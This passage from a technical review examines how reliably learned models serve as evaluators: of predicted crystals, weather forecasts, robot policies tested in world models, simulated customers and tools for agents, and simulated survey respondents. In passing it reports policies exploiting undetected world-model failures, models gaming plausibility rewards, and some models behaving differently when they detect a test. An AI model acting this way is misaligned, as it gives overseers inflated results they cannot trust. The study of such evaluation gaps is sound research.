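In their formal reply, *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also changed the claim of novelty to say that the materials were new to the prediction platform, but "not necessarily new to science".

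Much of the dispute is about what counts as success. The corrected article counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, while Leeman and colleagues treat most of these as known materials. Both can be right if the A-Lab made compounds that had the intended composition but were not new. They also disagree about the data. The corrected article maintains that, in all 36 cases, the pattern can't be matched satisfactorily unless the target is present. Reviewers assessed that re-analysis, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But a match that requires the target's basic structure doesn't show that its atoms are ordered as predicted.

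The corrected success rate, 36 of 57, also doesn't show that ranking by predicted stability helped. Calculations predicted that 50 of the targets were stable and the other seven nearly stable, and within that narrow range Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between predicted stability and success. Testing the ranking would have required a comparison group of candidates predicted to be less stable.

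The criticism of the A-Lab is separate from criticism of GNoME. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an assessment by Cheetham and Seshadri that covered GNoME's predictions but not the laboratory. They found little evidence that the predicted crystals were at once new, credible and useful.

### A stricter test of the predictions

A newer experiment, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter definition of success. The team tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and compared each X-ray pattern with ordered and disordered models.

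| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| Mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, product not identified | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the first row were clearly new. Two had already been reported, although the team had tried to exclude known compounds. Another was an ordered relative of a known compound. One database listed a compound as theoretical even though it was in the standard collection of known crystals.

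This is a success rate of about 9%, but not a general error rate for the databases, because the team used only one method of synthesis, and a compound that doesn't form in an arc furnace may form some other way. Di Gianluca and colleagues summarise earlier tests, whose results range from 15 successes in 16 attempts, within one well-understood chemical family, to none in 15.

A model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula would have been a useful filter. It gave nine of the ten compounds in the disordered row a probability above 50%, and the three new compounds 20% or less. It couldn't predict the other failures, since many compounds that separated into mixtures also had a low probability of disorder. Comparing databases also helped in some cases. For example, one database rated Ti₂Pt₈Si as slightly stable and another rated it as very unstable, and the compound did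 not form.

### Weather forecasts scored against a reanalysis

AI weather forecasting has a similar problem with its reference data. Weather stations are unevenly spread, so developers usually train on a *reanalysis*, a complete record of past weather that combines observations with a physical weather model. Many AI models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learned from a reanalysis called ERA5, and developers often score forecasts against it too. Observations correct the physical model, but where they are sparse, the reanalysis depends more on the physical model, and an AI model can learn the physical model's errors.

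Suppose the reanalysis is always 1 degree too warm in a certain valley. An AI forecast that reproduces it perfectly has an error of 0 when scored against the reanalysis, while a rival forecast that gets the true temperature right has an error of 1 degree. The ranking reverses when both are scored against a thermometer in the valley, because the AI forecast is then 1 degree off and the rival has no error.

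Scoring forecasts against station observations can also change the scores when no such bias exists. Suppose two forecasts typically differ from the reanalysis by 1.0 and 1.5 degrees, and the reanalysis typically differs from the stations by 2 degrees. If these differences are unrelated, their squares add, so the errors at the stations are √(1.0² + 2²) = 2.2 degrees and √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 degrees. The better forecast still ranks first, but its error is now 11% lower than the other's instead of 33% lower.

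Part of that 2-degree difference may arise because a thermometer measures one spot while the reanalysis averages over an area tens of kilometres wide, rather than from an error in the reanalysis. Any forecast on such a grid should therefore have higher errors at stations. If two forecasts swap rank when they are scored against stations instead of the reanalysis, that is better evidence that one of them has learned the reanalysis's mistakes, provided that both use grids of similar detail and receive the same corrections for local conditions.

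## Can a learned world model replace trials of robots and vehicles?

A learned world model can't yet replace real trials, but it can help a team decide which control programs to put through them. In the best recent tests, success rates in a world model came within a few percentage points of those on real robots. However, these tests cover few control programs, and world models often show failed attempts as successes. A world model's results are hardest to trust when the control program was trained inside that same model. For vehicles, simulated tests count under EU and UN rules only if the manufacturer has shown that the simulation is credible.

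### From one photograph to a verdict

A robot's *policy* is the program that chooses its movements from camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl". Testing a policy is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 2,500 trials that took 100 hours of human work, and nobody can return the objects to exactly the same positions after each trial.

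A test in a world model works as follows:

1. The tester gives the policy and the world model a real photograph of the scene.
2. The policy chooses a short series of movements.
3. The world model generates the video frames that it predicts would follow.
4. The policy receives these frames as if they came from its camera and chooses its next movements. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the time for the task runs out.
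5. A person, or a vision-language model that can interpret images as well as text, looks at the video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

The policy's score is its success rate. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced such a system, now known as WorldGym, with GPT-4o as the judge. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses the same system but takes the majority of five verdicts on each video, which reduces only the judge's random errors.

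A vision-language judge stacks one learned oracle on another. The world model predicts what happens, and the judge decides whether that counts as success. Suppose the world model shows 30% of real failures as successes, and the judge accepts 95% of videos that show a success and 5% of those that show a failure. The false-pass rate of the whole test is

*f* = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32

A perfect judge would only lower this to 0.30, because it would faithfully report successes that never happened.

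Quevedo and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, on genuine recordings. It accepted 95% of successful runs from a conventional simulator and 81% of successful runs by a real robot, and it rarely accepted failures. In a policy test, however, GPT-4o has to assess generated video, which can contain errors that no camera would record, such as an orange that disappears partway through the task.

### What correlation and MMRV leave out

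Researchers usually validate a world model by testing several policies both in the model and on a real robot. They most often measure agreement with the Pearson correlation *r* between the two sets of success rates. If one set is plotted against the other, *r* is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Another measure, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), is based on how the world model ranks the policies. Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the world model wrongly ranks above or below it. MMRV is the average of these violations over all policies, so it is 0 if the whole ranking is right.

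Suppose four policies really succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and three simulators score them:

| Simulator's scores | *r* | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 20 points |
| 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% | 1.00 | 0 | 27.5 points |
| 20%, 40%, 80%, 60% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10 points |

The simulator in the top row adds 20 points to every policy's score. Its correlation and ranking are perfect, but it gives the best policy a score of 100% when that policy fails one time in five. The next simulator compresses the scores into a narrower range and gives 70% to a policy that usually fails. The last one has the smallest average error, but a team using it to choose a policy would pick the wrong one. As with AI judges, ranking policies correctly doesn't show that a simulator's absolute scores are accurate.

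Both measures also depend on which policies the researchers include. If the true rates are 0%, 50%, 90% and 95%, and the world model swaps the top two, *r* is still 0.996 and MMRV is only 0.025. Researchers can easily raise the correlation by adding a few very poor policies, but developers usually need to choose between good policies.

### How closely do the scores match real trials?

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, tested 18 policies that varied in design and in the amount and quality of their training data. Each policy had 20 trials on a real robot and 50 in the world model, and the correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.88. Even a perfect world model would probably have fallen short of 1, because a policy that succeeds half the time could easily score from about 30% to 70% in 20 real trials.

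In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues reported an even closer match between predicted and real success rates. They ran 90 real trials for each of six policies and used GPT-5 to judge the generated videos. The correlation was 0.983, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.4 points. MMRV was 0.002 because the only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one success. The formula counts that difference of 1/90 for one policy and averages it over all six.

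GPT-5 was a reasonable choice of judge because the developers had used a Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to score the world model during training, so they had not optimised it for GPT-5's scores. The weakness is that Tu and colleagues gave the world model the first image and the policy's whole series of actions, so the policy never reacted to a generated frame. The actions may also hint at the outcome, since a robot that drops a cup often reaches for it again. Reconstructing a run from its actions is easier than predicting a new run, and if the actions come from a real trial, the reconstruction doesn't remove the need for that trial.

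Six policies are also very few, so the correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.998. This interval comes from converting *r* to *z* = ½ log((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* policies. Here *z* is 2.38 and the standard error is 0.58, so the interval for *z* is 1.25 to 3.51, which is then converted back to correlations.

The formula gives no interval for three policies, because *n* − 3 is zero. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.822 for three policies on three tasks, compared with 0.796 for an earlier world model. That difference means very little, because three pairs of unrelated numbers drawn from normal distributions have a correlation above 0.9 about 14% of the time. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) report a much larger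 difference. Changing how their world model encodes and decodes images raised the correlation with real results by up to 0.45, with a vision-language model as the judge.

Some studies avoid the shortage of real trials by using a conventional simulator, with hand-written physics, as the ground truth. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies in a world model and in a simulator called LIBERO, starting each policy from the same 300 scenes in both. The world model ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, with an average error of 2.8 points. This is good evidence that a world model can imitate LIBERO, whose physics is simpler and more regular than the real world's.

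| Study | Policies | Ground truth | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Real robots | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 | Real robot | 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | LIBERO simulator | 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| Bardhan and colleagues | 3 | Real robot | 0.822 | Cannot be calculated from 3 policies |

The intervals treat each policy as one independent observation. The intervals for the two larger real-robot studies overlap, so the figures don't show that one world model is better than the other.

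In the largest study, Ma and colleagues instead investigated what makes a world model a good evaluator. They collected 324,000 generated video segments from over 100 teams in a public competition. A complete trial contains 20 to 30 segments, so this is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 trials. Three people compared each video with the real run and scored it from 0 to 3. A video with the right outcome scored 3 if it looked realistic and 2 if it didn't, and one with the wrong outcome scored 1 or 0 on the same basis.

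The study found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than making frames look realistic. The resulting model, GigaWorld-1, beat strong competitors by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement. A gain on this scale is hard to interpret because a model that always gets the outcome right in ugly videos averages 2, the same as one that makes beautiful videos but gets half the outcomes wrong.

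Google DeepMind has also evaluated its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on its video model Veo. Yin and colleagues note that such work has mostly involved tasks with little physical contact, where the main question is whether the robot follows the instruction. Tu and colleagues built their world model on Nvidia's Cosmos 3, and *GroundedDream* (2026) tests a policy built on a smaller version of Cosmos 3. If a team builds both its policy and its evaluator on the same base model, the two share a source of error.

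### Failed grasps that succeed on screen

The characteristic error of these systems is *imagined success*, in which the world model shows a robot completing a task that it would fail in reality. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that misses an object, which rises with the gripper anyway.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with 240 action sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting. People judged the generated videos, and another conventional simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, supplied the true outcomes. A baseline world model's success rates were off by an average of 12.9 points, mostly because it turned failed grasps into successes when the true rate was low. Their model reduced the average error to 7.1 points. It overestimated some rates and underestimated others, so its bias was only 0.4 points. These figures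 are fairly coarse because each combination of task, policy and setting had only about ten sequences.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether released world models can distinguish success from failure. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the robot let go too early, and ran them in LIBERO to see whether they still succeeded. One world model also predicts a value for each action sequence, and they counted a value above 0.5 as a predicted success. On one group of tasks, it predicted success for 79% of the 484 actual failures but only about 70% of the actual successes.

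In the terms used for other oracles, *f* was 0.79 and *s* was 0.70. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of success by 0.88, so it was slightly worse than no evidence. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the model predicted success for about half of the failures and 44% of the successes.

A low rate of predicted success among failures does not show that a model is reliable either, because the model may be predicting failure for nearly everything. This happened on the group with the longest tasks, where the same model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures but also for fewer than 1% of the successes.

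Success that occurs only in a world model can change which policy looks best. Quevedo and colleagues added random noise to the movements of the OpenVLA policy, which had supplied some of their world model's training data. With a little noise, the policy succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the world model. With more noise, the figures were 6% and 28%, and with the most, 0% and 12%. They point out that the world model still ranked the three noisy versions correctly.

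But the world model *underestimated* the original policy. Averaged over four groups of tasks, OpenVLA without noise succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The world model gave a higher success rate to a policy that almost always fails than to one that usually succeeds. The margins of error are wide, about 15 points for the noisy policy, so another run might rank the two policies correctly, but the gap between them would still be much smaller than the true gap of 58 points.

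In newer work, too, learned models have made policies look more alike than they are. *GroundedDream* reports that two comparison models overestimated success most for the weakest policies. *PrimeSim* reports that its comparison model underestimated the three strongest policies, which succeed 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, scoring them at about 67%, 69% and 67%. The best policy ranked marginally last of the three, although the correlation over all eight policies was 0.91.

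### Why demonstrations teach a model to expect success

Most robot recordings come from people demonstrating a task, because developers collected them to train policies by imitation. They contain few missed grasps or dropped objects. They also usually show only one series of actions and one result for each scene. If every recording of a gripper near a cup ends with the cup in the air, a model can predict the ending well even if its prediction doesn't depend on whether the fingers closed around the cup.

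A policy trained on the same demonstrations has also seen little of what happens after a mistake, so it tends to fail in situations that the world model has not seen either. In those situations, the world model predicts the successful ending familiar from the demonstrations, so the policy passes the test.

Yin and colleagues collected examples of failure by letting a robot play. A vision-language model proposed tasks such as stacking or pushing objects, and an existing policy attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. The policy often failed, so the resulting 30 hours of recordings contained many more slips, collisions and missed grasps than human demonstrations did. When each world model was trained on six hours of data, the one trained on play predicted missed grasps and collisions more accurately than the one trained on demonstrations, and the two predicted successes about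 equally well.

Xu and colleagues used their altered demonstrations to train the model further as well as to test it. The share of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from about 80% to 30% on the original group of tasks, though the share averaged 38% over four repetitions of the training. The model also became slightly too pessimistic, missing 38% of real successes, up from about 31%. In tests on a real robot arm, a second world model given extra training only on successes made predictions that looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. With altered demonstrations in the extra training, it did so for 10 of 30.

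The most useful failures started from the same scene as a success. With these failures, the predicted values of successes and failures differed by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.014 with the same number of failures collected by running a policy. When two runs differ only in the robot's actions, the model has to use those actions to distinguish them.

Li and colleagues also altered recorded actions but didn't run them. They trained a reward model on videos in which people had marked physical defects, then used its scores to train the world model. Human inspectors then found defects in the robot's interactions with objects in 6% of test videos, down from 48%. This is much cheaper than real trials, but it adds a third learned oracle. The reward model can detect a floating cup, but not whether a plausible-looking grip would have held. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward events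 that look right but are physically wrong.

World models can also exploit such rewards. When Tu and colleagues rewarded their model only for physical plausibility, it tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible movements that contradicted the robot's actions. The team had to add a reward for following the actions.

### The right success rate with the wrong failures

A world model can predict how often a policy fails and still be wrong about how it fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. People and vision-language models labelled each failure by type and by stage of the task. A *planning* failure means choosing the wrong object or doing things in the wrong order, and an *execution* failure means attempting the right action but doing it badly.

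In the RoboTwin simulator, with 20 tasks and five policies, the predicted frequencies of these two types were off by an average of 16 to 34 points, depending on the world model. All seven models, including the one that best predicted overall success rates, were also poor at predicting which policies fail at which stage. Suppose a robot drops the cloth it is collecting, but the world model shows it reaching for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, so the success rate is right, but an engineer who watches the video will try to fix the robot's planning when the problem is its grip.

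Zhang and colleagues then chose pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's true success rate drops sharply, for example because a basket is a little further away. In RoboTwin, the world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, which often aims to find where a system stops being reliable. A team could estimate the average success rate correctly and still approve the robot for conditions in which it usually fails.

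### Training and testing in the same world model

Developers increasingly train policies inside world models, where mistakes don't break anything. Test results are hardest to judge when they come from the same world model the policy was trained in. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with a careful grip, which works 70% of the time both in reality and in the world model, or with a quick pinch, which works 20% of the time in reality but 95% in the world model. Training will favour the pinch. The robot's score in the world model will rise from 70% to 95% while its real success rate falls from 70% to 20%, and more tests in the same world model will keep giving a score of about 95%.

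Yin and colleagues saw something similar when they trained policies further in two world models and then tested them on a real robot. Training in the model based on play raised success on the robot by up to 65%. In the model based on human demonstrations, training became unstable as the policy began to exploit failures that the model didn't detect, and success on the robot fell.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) shows how much the choice of world model can matter. The researchers trained one policy in a world model and another in a repaired version of it, then gave each 200 trials on a real robot. Both policies faced the same arrangements of objects, in random order, and the operator didn't know which was running. The policy trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0% of trials, compared with 76.5% for the other. On a two-step task with a cup and a banana, the rates were 14% and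 62%. Because the trials used a real robot, errors in the world models couldn't affect how success was measured.

Testing in a separate simulator is cheaper than real trials. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains policies in each learned world but tests them in a conventional simulator, so a policy gains nothing from tricks that work only in the learned world. It evaluates transfer to real robots separately. However, the simulator also supplied the world model's data, so the two may share mistakes about real physics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that policies trained in imagined environments still need real or held-out trials, and that learned rewards need independent validation.

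### What vehicle regulators require

Carmakers have used simulation for decades, and regulators have rules for deciding when it counts. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow simulated tests as evidence if the manufacturer first shows that its simulation is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- *Capability*: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it.
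- *Accuracy*: how well it reproduces real data.
- *Correctness*: how sound its data and algorithms are.
- *Usability*: what training and experience its users need.
- *Fitness for purpose*: how well it suits the particular assessment.

The manufacturer has to compare the simulation with physical tests, state the conditions under which it is valid, and describe the remaining uncertainty. The approval authority reviews this evidence. UN guidelines for validating automated driving take a similar approach and treat simulation as one source of evidence alongside track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use.

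A high correlation across several driving systems would not meet these requirements, because approval concerns one vehicle and its actual safety margins. Suppose a car stops half a metre from a dummy pedestrian on the test track and two metres away in the simulation. If the simulation adds the same metre and a half to every car's margin, it will rank the cars perfectly but pass some that would have hit the dummy.

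These requirements could be harder to meet with learned world models for driving, such as GAIA-1, than with conventional simulators. An engineer can inspect the equation that a conventional simulator uses for tyre grip, but a learned model has no such equation, so the case for trusting it has to rely more on comparison with physical tests. According to Yin and colleagues, video models already produce consistent, realistic driving scenes, partly because driving involves little physical contact. But recorded drives contain very few crashes, just as robot demonstrations contain few dropped cups, so a driving model could learn that other cars always brake in time. Engineers can check for this by staging dangerous encounters on a track, with dummies and remotely controlled targets, and seeing whether the model predicts which ones end in a crash.

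## Can models simulate the users and tools that an agent is tested with?

Models can simulate users and tools well enough to expose faults in an AI agent, but not well enough to show how often it will succeed with real people. In one comparison, an agent completed 64% of customer-service tasks with people and up to 78% with simulated customers. Measured differences between agents, or between groups of people, can be more accurate than the scores, because an error that affects both scores equally cancels out. Agreement among simulators doesn't show that the error has canceled out, since they may all make the same mistakes.

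### A model plays the customer

*τ-bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can handle customer service for a shop or an airline. Another language model plays the customer, following private instructions such as to exchange a luggage set for the same one in red. The agent chats with this customer and can look up and change orders in a database. A program then checks that the final database is exactly as it should be and that the agent gave the customer the required information.

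The database and the final check are ordinary software, so no model decides the verdict. But a model writes the customer's messages, and these determine what the agent has to ask for and which misunderstandings it has to resolve.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks with each of seven models as the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its own instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it had passed an easier test. In one phone-support task that the agent passed, the simulated customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did.

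An AI judge counted these violations and missed some. On the phone-support tasks, a program found 54 conversations in which the customer skipped a required action, and the judge had found nothing wrong in 23 of them.

### What real customers do differently

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in *τ-bench*'s 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

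In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed little more than a name and postcode when asked, the agent's first lookup failed, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three. The two differed in similar ways across all the tasks:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
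|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also used more accusing language, while simulated customers tended to redirect the agent politely. To make the simulation more realistic, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to play a customer who reveals information gradually, pushes back and shows frustration. Its messages became less polite but no more emotional, and the agent's success rates moved further from those it achieved with people.

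A pass doesn't necessarily mean that the customer was satisfied either. Of the conversations that the program passed, people considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Of those that it failed, they considered 71% successful.

Real customers also make more mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent with participants from four countries and examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer alone was at fault in 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Tests with simulated customers therefore show less about how an agent copes with someone who misunderstands it.

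The simulated success rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks it had passed in three runs out of five, it succeeded only 39% of the time. Part of that 31% is probably chance, because some tasks that fail five times in a row would pass on a sixth attempt with the same simulated customer. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a gap that a single simulated customer cannot show.

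Developers can make simulated customers more difficult. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), simulated customers who wandered off topic lowered agents' success rates by an average of 29.1%. A more human-like simulator in *CRAB-Bench* (2026) cut pass rates by 19% to 57%. These results show that agents are fragile, but the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate estimates of how agents perform with real customers.

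Checks on individual conversations are more favourable to simulation. For *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of transcripts and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports that only four of 194 conversations contained an error by the simulated customer that could have prevented success. Scores could still be inflated, because a polite customer who has every detail ready is believable, but too many simulated customers are like that.

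### A model plays the tools

Agents book flights or move money by calling software tools, and mistakes with real tools can have real consequences. A model can write the tools' replies instead. *PhGPO* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model receives the tool's description, the agent's request and the recent history, and returns something that resembles real output. If the agent asks to cancel a booking, the model may reply that the booking is cancelled, even though no booking system exists.

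*ToolEmu*, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early safety test of this kind. One language model emulated 36 high-stakes tools in 144 test cases, and another judged whether the agent had done something harmful, so models produced both the events and the verdicts. To check these, human annotators read emulated runs and assessed whether the tools had behaved realistically and whether the agent had really failed. They judged that 68.8% of the identified failures would be genuine in the real world.

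The grading model marked even the safest agent as failing in 23.9% of cases. If 68.8% of those failures were real, the rate would be about 16%, not counting any failures the grader missed.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, ran the code for 400 tool calls and compared the true results with seven models' predictions of each tool's reply and the new state of the system. The models received the tool's code and the exact state before the call, so they had an easier task than an emulator that works only from a description and the conversation so far. They predicted the new state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call should have changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it should have changed something.

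Their replies were often right even when the state was wrong. On the calls that changed something, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 82% of the time but the right state only 21% of the time. Suppose an agent sells some shares, and the emulator correctly replies that the sale went through but leaves the shares in the account. If the agent finds them there later and sells them again, a grader may blame the agent for the emulator's mistake.

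The strict scoring counted a whole state as wrong if any field was wrong, even a timestamp that no model could predict without running the code. The main results also come from models that answered without extended reasoning.

Later projects have tried different remedies. *SynthTools* (2025) relies on its developers to check some emulated replies and on an AI judge, which is another surrogate, to check thousands more. *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses simulated tools written as code and compares their behaviour with records of the real ones. A simpler baseline did poorly in that comparison, often rejecting valid requests because of rules that the real tools don't have. Code can also contain the wrong rule, but it can keep a consistent record of which shares the agent has sold.

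### A model answers the survey

Researchers can also simulate a survey by asking a model to answer as a person from a given country, repeating this many times and counting the answers. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested six models from four families on 60 questions from two international surveys, using real answers from 12 countries as the ground truth.

The study distinguishes a *level*, the share of a country's people who choose an answer, from a *contrast*, the difference between two countries' shares. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 30% in another support a policy, but the simulators estimate 55% and 45%. Both estimated levels are 15 points too high, but the 10-point contrast is correct.

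The real errors followed this pattern only in part. Zerhoudi found that 58% of the error variance was shared across the simulators, and that 65% of this shared part was constant across countries. That divides the errors into three parts:

| Part of the error | Share of error variance | Cancels when countries are compared? | Visible as disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the simulators, same in every country | 38% | Yes | No |
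| Shared by the simulators, varies by country | 21% | No | No |
| Specific to one simulator | 42% | No | Yes |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The shared error is defined as the error of the six simulators' average, so only the top two rows affect that average. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes the constant part but combines the varying parts of both countries. If those parts are unrelated, the error variance falls from 58 to about 2 × 21 = 42, which would make the typical error about 15% smaller. The actual average error was 17% smaller, at 16.6 percentage points for contrasts compared with 19.9 for levels.

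Contrasts were therefore more accurate than levels, but many were still inaccurate. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as valid if its error was at most 10 points. About half of the contrasts were too uncertain to classify, and 63.7% of the rest were off by more than that.

Real answers from some countries can correct the level of simulated answers in others. Zerhoudi estimated the simulators' bias on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions instead raised the error to 24.6 points, so the improvement depended on knowing the bias for each question. The correction did not change how much the simulators disagreed, because it shifted all their answers equally.

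Agreement among simulators therefore can't show that a level or a contrast is right, just as agreement among AI judges can't show that their verdict is right. Disagreement is still a useful warning, especially for contrasts. Simulators disagreed more on an invalid contrast than on a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for levels. But after Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining contrasts that could be classified were still invalid.

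Other studies of simulated survey respondents give reasons for caution. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that averaging the real results of neighbouring countries estimated a country's overall results more accurately than the language models did. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real averages across the 27 EU countries ranged from 0.19 to 0.73, depending on the model and the outcome. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes simulated respondents as useful for piloting a questionnaire but not accurate enough to replace the survey.

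### Ranking agents with simulated users

Choosing between two agents depends on the difference between their scores, so an error that affects both scores equally doesn't change the choice. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users accepted 49.5% of one assistant's proposals when one model played the user and 80.0% when another did. Four assistants nevertheless ranked in the same order with all three user models. The experiment did not include real users, so all three models could have produced the same wrong order.

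Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, ranked nine agents by simulated users' reactions and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of agent pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best of six simulators scored 0.67, meaning 30 of the 36 pairs were in the same order and six were reversed. The simulator most faithful to real users overall scored only 0.44, with ten pairs reversed. The same AI judge labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so a bias in the judge could have made the rankings look more alike than they were.

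Simulated users can hide differences between agents by being too easily satisfied. In one case, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent produced the images, while another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, and the simulated user called both results "perfect". In the same study, instructing simulated users to favour a particular agent changed the agents' ranks, but none of the four existing methods for evaluating simulators detected it.

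An error may also fail to cancel because it depends on what the agent does. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a model the real messages so far and had it write the customer's next one. An AI judge then classified the real and simulated messages by the same method.

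The simulated messages were accurate for customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance to the sale, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% showed the customer considering the purchase, compared with 21.9%. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A pushy agent would therefore probably score higher than a patient one in a test with these simulated customers.

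Telling the model that it could lose interest made the simulated customers more reluctant in general, including those based on people who had really paid, so the gap between the two groups barely changed. Experiments with paid participants can't easily reveal this error, because a participant told to buy something never really decides against it.

### Failures that nobody could stage

Simulation is most useful for situations that testers can't create safely or often enough. For example, a simulated bank account lets them check whether an agent asks for confirmation before emptying it, without risking real money. A rare combination of a faulty tool and an ambiguous request might take years to occur naturally, but an emulator can produce it on demand.

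As in the satellite tests, testers can check each failure afterwards. *ToolEmu* reports reproducing six of seven severe failures on a real computer terminal.

Such checks can't help when a test finds no failures. If a simulated customer never gives a wrong order number, the test can't show how the agent would handle one. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Checking individual failures doesn't correct a success rate or a ranking either. For those, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same. If the budget for human testing is small, it makes sense to spend most of it on agents with similar simulated scores, since a modest error can reverse their order.

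## How much ground truth does a learned oracle need?

A learned oracle needs a random sample of ground-truth labels for each system it judges. If the oracle is no more accurate than the system, combining its verdicts with those labels can at most halve the number of labels needed, and errors it shares with the system usually make the reduction smaller. Methods that use no labels must rely on assumptions about the errors instead, often that the judges err independently. The labels can also be wrong, and the best way to check them is with a different kind of measurement.

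### Correcting the score

If a team knows an oracle's true-pass rate *s* and false-pass rate *f*, it can solve the pass-rate formula for the true accuracy:

*a* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

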